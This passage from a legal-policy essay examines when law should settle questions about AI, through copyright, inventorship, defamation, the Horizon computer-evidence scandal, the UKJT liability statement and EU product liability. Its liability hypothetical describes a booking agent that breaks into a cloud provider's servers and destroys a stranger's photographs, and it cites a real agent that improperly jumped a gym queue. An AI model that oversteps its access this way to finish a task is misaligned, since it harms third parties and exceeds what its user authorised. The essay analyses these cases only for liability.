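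Alsup assumed, as the authors claimed, that Anthropic's models had memorised their books almost word for word, and he still found the training fair. The authors had not alleged that Claude ever gave users an infringing copy, because other software filtered its output before it reached them. The memorisation argument decided the case in Munich, failed on the facts in London and made no difference in San Francisco. All three courts had access to the research on memorisation, but the cases differed in the type of model, the wording of the statutes and what the claimants had chosen to prove.

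### Inventors and legal persons

Thaler's patent applications named another of his machines, DABUS, as the inventor of a food container and a flashing light. Abbott led the project that filed them in several countries. Judges around the world therefore had to consider a scholar's proposal at about the same time, which gave it a fairer test than usual.

The argument that a machine can be an inventor succeeded once, before an Australian federal judge in 2021, but a full bench of five judges unanimously reversed the ruling the next year. In 2022 an American appeals court held that "individual" in the patent statute means a human being. In *Thaler v Comptroller-General of Patents* (2023), the UK Supreme Court unanimously held that an inventor under the Patents Act 1977 must also be a natural person. Lord Kitchin, who had decided the video game case as a trial judge, wrote in the judgment that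 the court was interpreting the Act as it stood, not deciding whether the law ought to protect inventions by machines.

Thaler also argued that the owner of a machine owns what it produces, just as the owner of a cow owns its calf, under a doctrine called accession. Kitchin rejected this because the doctrine concerns physical property and does not carry over to inventions. Two years later, Thaler made the argument again in his American copyright petition, citing a 2009 article on accession by Thomas Merrill. It has not succeeded in either country so far.

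All these judges avoided the larger question of whether an AI system could be a legal person. Lawrence Solum had examined it in "Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences" (1992) using two thought experiments. In one, an AI applies to serve as a trustee, managing money for someone else, and in the other, an AI claims constitutional rights for its own sake. Solum considered objections, including that an AI could not pay for its mistakes (he suggested insurance) and that it would lack consciousness or free will. He thought the answers should depend heavily on how such systems actually behaved, and that philosophy alone could not settle hard cases in advance.

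Scholars still cite the article constantly, and writers on AI personhood tend to follow its division of the subject, but it seems to have had no effect on any ruling. Howell gave a fair idea of the judicial attitude in a footnote to her 2023 decision against Thaler. Borrowing a phrase from the law professor Justin Hughes, she called the question of whether copyright might cover non-human sentient beings "fun conjecture for academics".

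Judges have not needed Solum's arguments on AI personhood because no case has required them to decide the question. Statutes settled the cases on whether AI can be an author or inventor. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the defendants relied on the rights of human users, not the chatbot's. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws denying legal personhood to AI without waiting for a dispute. A court in either state would have to follow the statute even if it found Solum's arguments convincing.

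### False statements

Courts have likewise treated the company as the party that may be liable when its chatbot or search engine states something false about a person. A Munich court issued the German ruling of June 2026 on AI Overviews, Google's search summaries. German judges already had a related precedent from 2013, when the Federal Court of Justice considered the case of a businessman whose name Google's autocomplete linked with "fraud" and "Scientology". It held that Google could be liable for such suggestions if it failed to act once it knew they were unlawful.

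An AI summary raises the further question of whose words it contains. Google can describe a list of links as a guide to what other people have written, but a summary consists of new sentences. This kind of question is familiar in the law of publication, and a court can consider it without a theory of artificial minds.

American scholarship had covered the issue more thoroughly before courts ruled on it. In "Large Libel Models?" (2023), Eugene Volokh argued that AI companies can be liable for defamation under existing rules, and that a general warning about errors should not protect them, just as a newspaper could not escape liability by announcing that some of its stories might be false. The first American court to decide such a case, *Walters v. OpenAI*, gave warnings more weight. The Georgia judge relied partly on ChatGPT's disclaimers in finding that a reasonable reader would not have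 taken its output as fact. The journalist who received the false summary had seen those warnings, had access to the real court document and soon worked out that the story was untrue. Walters, a radio host, also lost because he had not shown fault or any harm.

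## The argument for waiting, and the harm done by early mistakes

In *Walters v. OpenAI*, the Georgia judge had evidence of how one journalist had actually read ChatGPT's false summary. Nobody who wrote about AI and defamation before that dispute could have had it. Some lawyers think most new legal questions are like this, and that an answer given too early can do lasting harm. Their argument has four steps:

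1. The facts that decide a dispute are unknown until people use the technology.
2. Opposing parties with something to lose expose mistakes that the author of a report would miss.
3. An early answer persists once a legislature or court has adopted it, even if it was wrong.
4. Courts and lawmakers should therefore wait for real disputes.

The argument for waiting depends heavily on lock-in, where an early legal answer persists after the facts it assumed prove wrong or change. If officials corrected every mistake as soon as they noticed it, answering early would carry little risk.

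### Facts that arrive too late

People often misjudge a technology before it is in wide use. In the early 1900s a Royal Commission on the motor car thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, used this example in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), but he also saw a problem with waiting. He argued that while a technology is new, a government can change it easily but knows too little about the harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, jobs and investments depend on the technology, and change has become "expensive, difficult and time consuming".

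Waiting solves only half of Collingridge's dilemma, because a government that waits learns more about a technology but loses control over it. Collingridge preferred to make early decisions that are easy to monitor and reverse. A legislature might, for example, pass a statute that expires after five years unless legislators vote to renew it.

### Opponents with unequal means

Cross-examination exposes errors only if both sides can investigate. The American legal scholar Marc Galanter pointed out in 1974 that many lawsuits set a "repeat player", such as an insurer with hundreds of similar cases, against someone who will go to court only once. The repeat player has better records and more experienced lawyers. It can also plan for later cases by settling claims that might produce an unfavorable precedent and fighting the ones it expects to win, so the judge sees only the disputes that suit the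 repeat player.

### Rules now or standards later

"Rules Versus Standards" (1992), by the economist and lawyer Louis Kaplow, treats the difference between a rule and a standard as one of timing. If lawmakers write a rule, such as a speed limit, they decide what is allowed before people act. If they write a standard, such as a duty to drive reasonably, a court decides afterwards. A rule costs more to write because someone has to study the problem first, but a standard costs more each time a person asks a lawyer what it requires or a court applies it. Whether it is better to settle a question in advance therefore depends partly on how often the question comes up.

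Suppose a detailed rule on AI agents costs £2 million to prepare and £10,000 to apply in each dispute, while a general standard costs £200,000 to prepare and £50,000 to apply in each dispute.

| Number of disputes | Total cost of the rule | Total cost of the standard |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | £2.1 million | £0.7 million |
| 45 | £2.45 million | £2.45 million |
| 200 | £4 million | £10.2 million |

With more than 45 disputes, the rule is cheaper. But suppose lawmakers wrote it too early, so that it gives the wrong answer in one extra case in 20, and each wrong answer does £1 million of harm. That adds an average of £50,000 to the cost of each dispute, more than the £40,000 the rule saves. The standard is then cheaper however many disputes there are, and the rule does more harm the more often courts apply it.

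A standard can also turn into a rule. Once an appeal court has decided what is reasonable for a developer of AI agents, lower courts must follow that decision, as the High Court had to follow *OBG v Allan* in the stolen bitcoin case. Lock-in is therefore a reason to be careful about any binding answer, including one from a court.

### The law that applies in the meantime

People who oppose waiting often say that the law lags behind technology and must catch up. The Australian law professor Lyria Bennett Moses criticised this view in "Recurring Dilemmas" (2007) because it lumps together problems that need different responses. A new technology may need a special rule, such as a ban. Existing law may be unclear, as it was for bitcoin. An old rule may cover too much or too little, as when Britain's cloning ban did not cover the method used to create Dolly the sheep. Or the reason for a rule may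 have disappeared. Much of the law has none of these problems. For example, existing theft law already covers stealing a drone.

Her analysis weakens the case for both hurrying and waiting. A new invention does not by itself show that the law needs to change, but a legislature that waits leaves in force older law that may suit the new facts badly. In England, courts came to apply an old presumption about mechanical instruments to evidence from large computer systems, with terrible results.

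### The repeal of section 69

Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 restricted the use of computer records in criminal trials. Anyone relying on a record had to show that there was no reason to think improper use had made it inaccurate, and that the computer had been working properly or that any fault had not affected the record. In 1997, after a consultation, the Law Commission recommended repealing the section without replacing it. Courts would then presume that a computer had been working properly unless there was evidence otherwise, as they already did for mechanical instruments.

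*The Law Commission and section 69* (Christie, 2023) describes the Commission's five complaints about the section. The section did not deal with what the Commission thought was the main cause of inaccuracy, people entering the wrong data. Advances in technology were making it harder to comply with. A business that received a record from someone else's computer could not vouch for that computer. The section applied to a printout but not to an expert who had relied on a computer, which seemed illogical. The last complaint, about a High Court ruling on a breath-testing machine with a faulty clock, no longer applied after the House of Lords reversed that ruling.

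Several of these complaints were reasonable, but the Commission misunderstood computer error. It relied on a remark by Colin Tapper, an Oxford expert on computers and law, that most errors either come from the data or are immediately detectable. Christie replies that errors people detect immediately seldom cause trouble in court. The dangerous ones stay hidden until something triggers them. According to Christie, two of the three main experts whose work the Commission cited have confirmed that it misrepresented them.

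Section 69 had a similar weakness. In *The Law Commission presumption concerning the dependability of computer evidence*, Ladkin, Littlewood and colleagues (2020) argue that neither the section nor the presumption reflects how software behaves. A large program can keep correct accounts for thousands of users and wrong ones for a few, so asking whether "the computer" was working properly may not reveal the fault.

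Writing too early did not cause the Commission's mistake. By 1997 businesses had used computers for decades, and the experts the Commission cited understood hidden faults. Waiting for a court would not have helped much. The Lords heard both sides before deciding the breath-test case earlier that year, yet Lord Hoffmann said that "one needs no expertise in electronics" to know whether a computer is working properly.

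The consultation failed to correct the mistake because the people who stood to lose from it were largely absent. Future defendants did not yet know that they had an interest in the question. Christie lists responses from the Post Office, the Inland Revenue, BT, the Crown Prosecution Service and the Department of Trade and Industry, all of which wanted repeal without replacement. According to the Law Gazette, the Commission said that the vast majority of its respondents believed the new arrangement "would work fairly".

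In letters to the Commission, the Post Office (1995) explained its own interest. It prosecuted sub-postmasters, the self-employed people who run local branches, many of whom had begun to keep their accounts on computers. The sub-postmaster was often the only person who could give the evidence that section 69 required. Without a confession or other direct evidence, the Post Office might lose a case for that reason alone.

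The government told Parliament in December 1998 that the Commission's report was "thorough and comprehensive", according to Hansard (1998). Hansard also records that a minister asked the Lords the following July to accept amendments implementing the recommendation to repeal section 69. This is an unusually clear example of a recommendation being taken up through legislation. But five powerful institutions wanted the same change and might have persuaded ministers without the Commission's help.

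### Horizon in court

The repeal took effect in April 2000, while the Post Office was installing Fujitsu's Horizon accounting system in its branches. When Horizon showed less money than a branch should have had, the Post Office demanded that the sub-postmaster make up the difference, and it often prosecuted. It was the alleged victim in these cases and usually also investigated and prosecuted them. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) puts the number of convictions between 1999 and 2015 at more than 900, compared with 90 in the previous 11 years. Some sub-postmasters went to prison, and many lost their savings or their homes.

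The courts did not examine Horizon thoroughly until about 550 sub-postmasters sued together in *Bates v Post Office*. In December 2019 Mr Justice Fraser found that bugs had caused false shortfalls in branch accounts and that Fujitsu staff could alter those accounts remotely. He held that the original version of Horizon "was not remotely robust". One bug made a branch's accounts appear to balance while the central system recorded a discrepancy for which the sub-postmaster was liable. Christie notes that users could not detect it. Post Office and Fujitsu staff had discussed this bug in 2010, and wrote in their notes that news of it might affect court cases in which branches were disputing Horizon's figures.

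In the criminal appeals that followed, the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions (*Hamilton v Post Office*, April 2021). It found that the Post Office had known of serious questions about Horizon's reliability but had not properly investigated them or disclosed to defendants what it knew. The judges said the Post Office had "effectively sought to reverse the burden of proof" by insisting that every shortfall was a real loss. In May 2024 Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions by statute.

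### How much did the repeal contribute?

The rise from 90 convictions to more than 900 is not enough to show whether the repeal of section 69 did harm, because the new accounting system and the new law of evidence arrived at almost the same time. The best evidence against the repeal is the Post Office's statement that section 69 could make it lose cases. Green (2023), in *Computer says guilty*, thinks the prosecutions may well have gone differently if section 69 had still been in force. Prosecutors would have needed someone to vouch for Horizon, and the defence could have questioned that person about known faults.

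But the obstacle that the Post Office described in 1995 came from computers that only the sub-postmaster used. Horizon was a network, and Fujitsu's employees could have vouched for it. Many of them did so anyway, long after section 69 was repealed, in standard witness statements containing a sentence closely modelled on it. The sentence said that the system had been operating properly or that any fault had not affected the records. Section 69 had never been very demanding, either. In *R v Shephard* (1993), the House of Lords let a store detective satisfy it by testifying that the shop's tills were working.

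An earlier Post Office scandal suggests that section 69 would have given limited protection. Before Horizon, some branches ran a program called Capture on separate computers. *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (Parallel Parliament, 2026) records Lord Beamish, who has campaigned for the people affected, saying that the program was wrong and that fewer than 30 cases involved it. At least one of these prosecutions took place in 1998, when section 69 was still law, according to Parallel Parliament. *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'* (Flinders, 2026) reports that an influential group has told the Post Office there is a "clear case" that the Capture convictions are unsafe. Section 69 never applied in Scotland, and independent prosecutors brought the cases there, yet Scottish courts also convicted sub-postmasters on Horizon evidence.

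*Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers*, on the website Post Office Scandal, says that to its author's knowledge nobody ever quoted the presumption in a case against a sub-postmaster. The presumption could still have affected these cases by influencing guilty pleas. Many defendants pleaded guilty to false accounting, often to avoid a charge of theft, and a lawyer deciding whether to advise a guilty plea would have considered who had to prove what.

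The repeal probably made some convictions easier to obtain, but the Post Office's failure to disclose what it knew did more harm. Under the presumption, a defendant who produced evidence of a fault could make the prosecution prove that Horizon was working, but the Post Office and Fujitsu held most of that evidence. According to National Technology News' *UK government to examine the presumption that computer evidence is always correct*, the government has said that changing the presumption would not by itself stop someone from misleading a court.

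### Still under review in 2026

The Commission's answer has long outlasted the belief that it was right. After the 2019 judgment, the Ministry of Justice asked a group of lawyers and computer scientists for advice, and the Institute of Advanced Legal Studies' *Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence* (2020) announced the publication of that advice. The group proposed that anyone relying on a computer system should first disclose its known bugs and security problems. If these raised doubts, that party would have to show that they had not affected the evidence.

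The government did not take up the proposal. In May 2022 a minister said there were "no plans to review the presumption", because it applied widely and a defendant could rebut it (Parallel Parliament's *Admissibility of Evidence* (2022)). In April 2024 the government argued that almost all criminal cases rely on computer evidence, so changing the burden of proof could impede prosecutors. Baroness Kidron, a campaigner on technology policy, later asked how evidence so pervasive could be allowed to "remain above the law".

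This is an example of the problem Collingridge described. Reform was easy in 1997, when fewer prosecutions depended on software, but few people saw the need for it. By 2024 the need was obvious, but the number of cases that relied on the presumption had become the main argument for keeping it.

In January 2025 the government finally opened a call for evidence, the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). It proposed limiting any reform to evidence that software generates, including AI output. The reform would not cover text messages, photographs or breathalyser readings. The call closed that April. According to Computer Weekly, the judge from the Horizon trial was among those who saw no simple replacement for the current law.

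Members of the House of Lords tried to move faster. In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed bringing back section 69, then withdrew the amendment (Parallel Parliament). Her revised version in March would have abolished the presumption and let courts admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody reasonably could, or if the judge was satisfied that it was reliable. She withdrew that too, after the minister promised to deal with the problem through court rules. In the same debate, Lord Arbuthnot said that France, Germany and India all have stricter requirements for computer evidence and that their criminal courts still function (Parallel Parliament). His comparison is a good answer to the claim that the presumption has become too useful to change.

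The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes those rules, is cautious. Its *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) warn of "potentially severe consequences" if prosecutors had to prove in every case that a computer was working correctly. The committee approved draft rules for ministers to discuss with the peers. The drafts are meant to improve compliance with existing statutes, one of which expressly preserves the presumption that a mechanical device was properly set, so they are unlikely to remove the presumption. The committee's worry about cost is sensible, but like the Commission, it concentrates on the cost of proving that computers work. Kaplow's method would also count the harm done when a court wrongly assumes that they do.

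Both section 69 and the presumption concern whether a computer was "operating properly", a question that is even less useful for AI. A face recognition system may operate exactly as its designers intended and still misidentify some people, so knowing that it was operating properly would not help a jury much in deciding whether it had identified the right person. Probable Futures, a research project on AI in policing and justice, told the government that the errors of probabilistic technology can be important evidence for the defence.

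### When the first case is a bad one

The Horizon cases also show what can happen when everyone relies on litigation to find a mistake. In 2007, twelve years before *Bates*, the High Court heard the Post Office's claim against Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Bridlington, for about £25,000 that Horizon showed as missing. Castleton blamed the system, but he had no lawyer by the time of the trial and little access to Fujitsu's records. The judge found that Horizon had been working properly in all material respects. Castleton had to pay the Post Office's legal costs of about £321,000 and went bankrupt.

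The judge had real facts and two opposing parties but still reached the wrong conclusion about Horizon. His ruling did not bind later courts on whether the system worked, because that was a finding of fact, but it did have an effect outside court. A Post Office lawyer wrote that the judgment would help discourage other sub-postmasters from blaming Horizon. A group of claimants with funding, expert witnesses and access to Fujitsu's error records eventually won on the same issue.

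The two sides in *Bates* agreed a settlement of about £58 million only five days before Fraser published his findings on Horizon, the most important ruling in the case. If they had settled before the trial, the Court of Appeal would have had much less to work with in 2021. The parties in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* settled before an appeal court could review the speech question.

The cases that reach court are an unrepresentative sample of the disputes that a technology causes. George Priest and Benjamin Klein argued in 1984 that parties usually settle when both can predict who would win, so trials come mostly from disputes that look close or that the parties judge differently. Parties that litigate often, which Galanter called repeat players, add a further bias because they choose which disputes to fight. People who never discover that software has harmed them do not sue. A court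 that waits for a real case gets better evidence about that case, but may learn little about the others that its ruling will govern.

### Fixing an answer and mapping the options

People who reason about legal questions in advance can tell officials or judges what to do, or they can set out the possible answers, the factual assumptions behind each, and who would suffer if those assumptions proved wrong. The argument for waiting is much stronger against the first approach. In 1997 the Commission could have explained that the presumption would be safe if software errors were usually obvious and defendants could get the records they needed to prove the others. Readers would then have known what to check once Horizon was in use, and a defence lawyer could have cited the passage when the Post Office refused to hand over records.

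Mapping the options has its own risks. The list may leave out the best one, and readers may not notice. The Commission compared section 69 with repeal, but gave little attention to keeping a duty to disclose known faults. Offering a choice also does little good if everyone who replies has the same interest. When the Post Office responded to a paper with numbered options in 1995, it wrote that it preferred "Option 2".

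Lawmakers sometimes have to settle on an answer, because a trial judge must either admit a printout or exclude it, but they can make that answer easier to correct. Parliament could have suspended section 69 for five years and required a report on how defendants had fared, which would have reopened the question while the Horizon prosecutions were under way. But such a review works only if it reaches the people the rule has harmed, and in 2005 many sub-postmasters still believed they were the only ones with a problem.

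American federal rule-makers recently published a proposal and then chose to wait. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025) put forward a draft Rule 707 for public comment. Under the draft, machine-generated evidence offered without an expert witness would have to meet the same reliability test as expert testimony. In May 2026 the Advisory Committee decided not to recommend the rule for the time being, revised the text and planned further study.

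The consultation exposed a problem in the wording before any court had to apply it. According to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*, law professor Andrea Roth suggested replacing "machine-generated evidence" with "computer-generated conclusions" to describe the relevant evidence more precisely. Roth also answered critics who feared that the rule would let parties introduce AI evidence without a human expert. She wrote that the existing rules already allow this, and those rules remain in force while the committee continues its study.

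## What the record implies for AI governance now

Like the American rule-makers, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce thinks existing law is adequate for now. It thinks the ordinary law of England and Wales can handle most claims for harm caused by AI, but to help judges apply that law, it published a *Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms* of about 130 pages on 7 July 2026.

Sir Geoffrey Vos, who chairs the taskforce, is now Master of the Rolls, the head of civil justice in England and Wales. Vos (2026), in *John Lehane Memorial Lecture*, made the commercial argument that businesses choose legal systems where they can find out early who will pay if things go wrong. The taskforce's job includes promoting English law, according to 5RB's *‘Liability for AI Harms’ Legal Statement published*, so it had little reason to find English law unprepared. Its conclusions may still be right, but they need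 checking.

### What the taskforce concluded

Six barristers led by Matthew Lavy wrote the statement after consulting on a draft in January and February. LawtechUK's list of advisers includes David Quest, who helped draft the 2019 cryptoasset statement, and Ryan Abbott, the law professor behind Thaler's attempts to have a machine recognised as an inventor.

The drafters define AI as "a technology that is autonomous". SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) lists the features that they think create legal uncertainty: outputs that can't be predicted from the inputs, reasoning that can't be inspected, and little user control over the result. The trading programs in *Quoine* would probably fall outside this definition because they followed fixed rules. The definition should stay useful longer than one based on today's language models, but a judge may have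 to decide how unpredictable software must be to count as AI.

The legal reasoning starts from the premise that an AI system is not a legal person, so it can't be liable for anything. Nobody can therefore be vicariously liable for it in the way an employer is for an employee's wrongs. An employer can still be liable if an employee uses AI carelessly. Some organisations also owe duties they can't pass to anyone else. If a hospital trust buys a diagnostic tool that misses a patient's cancer, the trust may have to compensate the patient even if it chose the tool carefully. It could then try to recover money from the developer.

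Contract will usually decide who pays when the parties have dealt with each other. Between strangers, the main claim is negligence. The drafters think a careless user will probably be liable for foreseeable harm. The developer of a narrow application, such as a tool for reading scans, may also be liable if it should have known that the tool makes dangerous errors that radiologists find hard to spot. The developer of a foundation model, a general-purpose model that other companies build applications on, is unlikely to be liable for uses it could not foresee.

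Causation is harder because a claimant must normally show that the loss would not have happened but for the defendant's carelessness, and nobody may be able to reconstruct why an AI system acted as it did. Mandagere (2026), in *You could be liable for not using AI*, describes the drafters' answers. If a developer should have kept records but did not, a court can take a generous view of the claimant's evidence, as the Court of Appeal did in 2010 in a deafness case against a shipping company that had failed to measure noise. If the cause cannot be established scientifically, a court might extend *Fairchild v Glenhaven* (2002). In that case the House of Lords allowed claims by workers with mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, against employers that had materially increased their risk, although nobody could prove whose asbestos had caused the disease.

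The UKJT drafters' most original argument concerns an AI system's autonomous acts. A criminal's independent decision usually breaks the chain of causation, so a knife manufacturer is not liable for a stabbing. The drafters compare an autonomous system to a child, whose deliberate acts usually do not break the chain because a child's autonomy is limited. According to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), they think it "highly likely" that a developer or deployer will be liable for a system's autonomous acts unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable.

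On false statements, they expect a company to be liable for what a chatbot says if the company presents it as speaking on its behalf. A Canadian tribunal had already reached that result in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), where the airline's chatbot gave a grieving passenger wrong information about discounted fares. Deceit also requires that some person intended the falsehood or was reckless about it. In defamation, anyone who "participated in, or authorised" the publication may be liable. A company that reviews AI output before publishing it is more likely to meet that test, but Whittaker, in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, notes that several common defences are unavailable for statements that no human reviewed.

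The suggestion that a professional may be negligent for not using AI has surprised lawyers more than any other. One of the drafters' examples is a solicitor who fails to tell a client that software could help review a very large set of documents.

### Where the statement is open to attack

Lavy told the Law Gazette that the drafters "deliberately avoided expressing an opinion of what the law should be". That description fits the basic points, such as AI's lack of legal personality, better than it fits the comparison with children or the extension of *Fairchild*, which English courts have yet to adopt for AI. Like Warren and Brandeis in 1890, the drafters present some propositions as existing law even though a court would first have to accept them.

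The change in position on defamation between the January draft and the July text shows how unsettled existing law can be. The draft divided publishers into primary ones, who create a statement, and secondary ones, who pass it on. The July text dropped that division, which Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) calls perhaps the most significant change. A judge hearing an AI defamation case in March would have found different guidance from a judge hearing one in August.

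In *AI liability*, A&O Shearman doubts the comparison with knives because misuse of a powerful model could do far wider damage. The firm also points to *Begum v Maran* (2021), in which the Court of Appeal thought it arguable that a shipbroker owed a duty to workers in Bangladesh after selling a ship that it knew would end up in a dangerous breaking yard. But it agrees with the drafters that courts will rarely hold the developer of a general-purpose model liable for misuse, since judges dislike duties owed to an unlimited class of people.

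Another of its concerns is that a developer that has been issuing safety updates may be more likely to owe a duty of care. The drafters took this idea from *Tulip Trading*, the case about bitcoin software developers. It could give developers a reason not to issue updates, though A&O Shearman thinks the risk of being sued for leaving a known fault unrepaired outweighs that incentive.

Even if the statement is correct, victims will receive nothing when nobody was careless and the AI was not part of a physical product. Lavy conceded that certainty on causation might have to wait for decided cases, but he considered the gap more theoretical than real. The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers, whose members act for victims, welcomed the draft in its *Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) but asked for more on personal injury. Ian Jeffery, chief executive of the Law Society, said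 that it "needs to be easier to legally prove" what caused AI harm, according to CMS's *Who pays when AI causes harm?* (2026).

No published judgment seems to have cited the statement by early December 2026. This is weak evidence about its quality, because the drafters found no sign that an English court had applied negligence law to an AI failure. A court cited the cryptoasset statement quickly because victims of hacking needed urgent injunctions, but a negligence claim can take years to reach trial.

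The law firm Mills & Reeve still expects the AI statement to shape judicial thinking. The drafters, who are more guarded, say they do not intend to give legal advice and warn readers not to rely on the text in any particular circumstances.

### Statutes and projects under way

The European Union has gone further by legislation. Its revised, no-fault Product Liability Directive treats software and AI systems as products and allows claims against software developers, as Bird & Bird's *Law Commission announces review of the UK’s product liability regime* explains. A court can presume a product was defective if, for example, the manufacturer withholds evidence it should have disclosed.

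The directive will help few people at first. According to Weightmans' *The Law Commission has launched its first review of product liability law*, it covers only products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to implement it. If a member state misses that deadline, victims there cannot rely on the directive directly against a private company, but its judges must interpret existing national law in line with the directive where they can.

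A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier for people suing on the basis of fault to obtain evidence, and would have let courts presume causation in some cases. On 11 February 2025, the European Commission announced that it was withdrawing the proposal. A lawyer can still borrow its arguments, but it binds nobody, and a judge might take the withdrawal as a reason to be cautious about them.

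Even the surviving directive leaves questions that legal reasoning could address in advance. In June 2026 the European Law Institute, a private association of lawyers and scholars, published a supplement on whether an online service counts as a product. The institute thinks a service may be covered if it is itself software put on the market, if it is supplied by defective software running in the background, or if it is a component of a product such as an app. Vos argues that such complexities will cause confusion. He has a competing legal system to promote, but judges will need help with these distinctions.

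England still applies the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which generally covers AI only when it is built into a physical product. The Law Commission opened a consultation on changing this on 8 October 2026. Its paper, *Product liability*, proposes to treat software and AI systems as products however people receive them, and to compensate consumers for destroyed or corrupted data. It would also let courts presume a defect where proof is exceptionally difficult. The final report should follow in late 2027, and Parliament would then have to act. The Commission's separate project on automated decisions by public bodies covers issues that the taskforce excluded.

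In the United States, the American Law Institute, whose Restatement helped spread Prosser's four privacy torts, began a project on civil liability for AI in 2024. The text becomes the Institute's official position only when the Institute's council and members approve it, and even then courts may ignore it. In Congress, the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would let people sue AI developers under a federal product liability law. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would instead protect developers from some claims when professionals use their tools, if the developers disclose enough about how the tools work. Either bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it by early January 2027.

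### Alice's agent in three courts

Alice's agent, which broke into a cloud provider's servers to finish booking a class, is a good test of these documents. Vos mentioned a milder Australian incident in which an agent improperly moved its owner up the queue for gym classes. Suppose Alice's agent also destroyed the family photographs of Ben, another of the provider's customers. Ben and the provider sue Company Y, which supplied the agent. The table shows what their lawyers could use at each step.

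| Question | England | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can be liable? | The taskforce's statement: only people and companies. Persuasive | The revised directive: manufacturers, including software developers. Binding through national law | Assembly Bill 316: Company Y can't blame the agent's autonomy. Binding |
| What did Company Y do wrong? | The statement and industry guidance on reasonable care. Persuasive | The directive: a defect is enough. Binding. The European Law Institute on what counts as a product. Persuasive | Precedents on negligence. Binding. The American Law Institute's work, if approved. Persuasive |
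| Did that cause the loss? | The statement's comparison with children. Persuasive | The directive's presumptions. Binding | Precedents on causation. Binding. Scholarship on AI agents. Persuasive |
| Does the law compensate this kind of loss? | Precedents on economic loss. Binding. The Law Commission's proposals. Persuasive at most | The directive: Ben's photographs but not the provider's income. Binding | *Intel v. Hamidi*, for a trespass claim. Binding |

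In England, the statement would help both claimants with the first three questions, but the provider might still lose on the last. In *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1972), contractors carelessly cut a factory's electricity supply. The Court of Appeal compensated the factory for metal ruined in the furnace but not for profits it lost while the power was off. Income that a cloud provider loses while its servers are down looks much like those profits. The provider would have to persuade the judge that altering the data on a server physically damages the server, or that Company Y had assumed some responsibility towards the provider, which is hard to show between strangers.

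Ben cannot use the 1987 Act because the agent is pure software. The Law Commission's proposals would fill both gaps in his case by covering software and lost data, but they could weaken his case if it came to court now. Company Y's lawyer could argue that the proposals suggest current law does not protect him. Easterbrook rejected that kind of inference in *ProCD*, but the judge in *Yuen* counted the Commission's restraint against the claimant.

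A court in the EU might find for Ben fairly easily if the agent went on sale after the deadline. He is a private person, his photographs were not for work, and people are surely entitled to expect that a booking assistant will not break into servers. Companies cannot claim under the directive, so the provider would have to rely on national fault law, which the withdrawn proposal was meant to improve.

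In California, the provider could plead trespass to chattels. *Hamidi* requires harm to the computer or its functioning, and the downtime meets that requirement. But the tort also requires that someone intended to interfere with the servers, and Alice only wanted to book a class. No binding authority clearly establishes whether an agent's choice can count as its user's or supplier's intention. Gervais and Nay's proposal to give legal effect to an agent's acts could influence a judge's reasoning on this question.

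The English claims would probably depend on whether a break-in was foreseeable. Pinsent Masons reads the statement to mean that a developer is more likely to be liable the more its system can do without human input. But according to A&O Shearman, the drafters also acknowledge that courts may struggle to impose liability at higher levels of autonomy unless tort law develops further. The two positions are hard to reconcile in a case like Alice's, where the agent's behaviour is highly autonomous and far from its task.

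The victims' lawyers could use IMDA's paper as evidence even if the judge accepted none of its legal analysis. Once a government agency has published a story about a booking agent that hacks a server, a company that sells booking agents will find it harder to claim that nobody could have imagined this. Company Y could answer that lawyers imagine many unlikely things, but every published incident would weaken that answer. Advance writing may therefore influence a ruling by changing what a reasonable developer ought to have known.

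### Safety frameworks as evidence of care

The largest AI developers publish frameworks, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, that describe which dangerous capabilities they test for and what safeguards they will apply. A developer accused of negligence could cite its framework as proof of care, and a claimant could cite any part the developer did not follow.

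English lawyers expect courts to give weight to documents of this general kind. Mandagere reports that the taskforce's drafters regard industry guidance, along with expert evidence, as a "useful yardstick". Mishcon de Reya expects the Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors' guidance on AI to influence how courts judge surveyors. A&O Shearman thinks that extensive safeguards may show that a model developer met the required standard.

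Older cases suggest that courts will give such documents weight but keep the final decision. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs missed weather warnings because they had no working radios, and lost their barges in a storm. Most other tug owners did not supply radios either. An American appeals court still held the owners liable, reasoning that an entire industry may be too slow to adopt a precaution. Judge Learned Hand wrote that "courts must in the end say what is required".

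Official codes have protected defendants better. In *Baker v Quantum Clothing* (2011), knitting workers had lost some of their hearing at noise levels below the 90-decibel limit in a 1972 government code. The UK Supreme Court held by three votes to two that an ordinary employer was entitled to rely on the code until the late 1980s. Two large companies that understood the danger better had to act sooner.

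Both cases weaken the position of a frontier developer that relies on its own framework. A company's framework is not a public code, and the company can rewrite it. Frontier developers also know more about their models than anyone else, so a court that followed *Baker* might expect more of them than of the businesses that buy their products.

A developer's failure to follow its own framework helps a claimant more than compliance helps the developer, but it will not win a case by itself. New York's highest court held in *Gilson v. Metropolitan Opera* (2005) that breaking an internal rule is not evidence of negligence if the rule demanded more than reasonable care. If it were, a company could protect itself by promising less. In California, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has required the largest developers to publish a framework and comply with it since January 2026.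 Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties under that law, so a private claimant would still need an ordinary claim.

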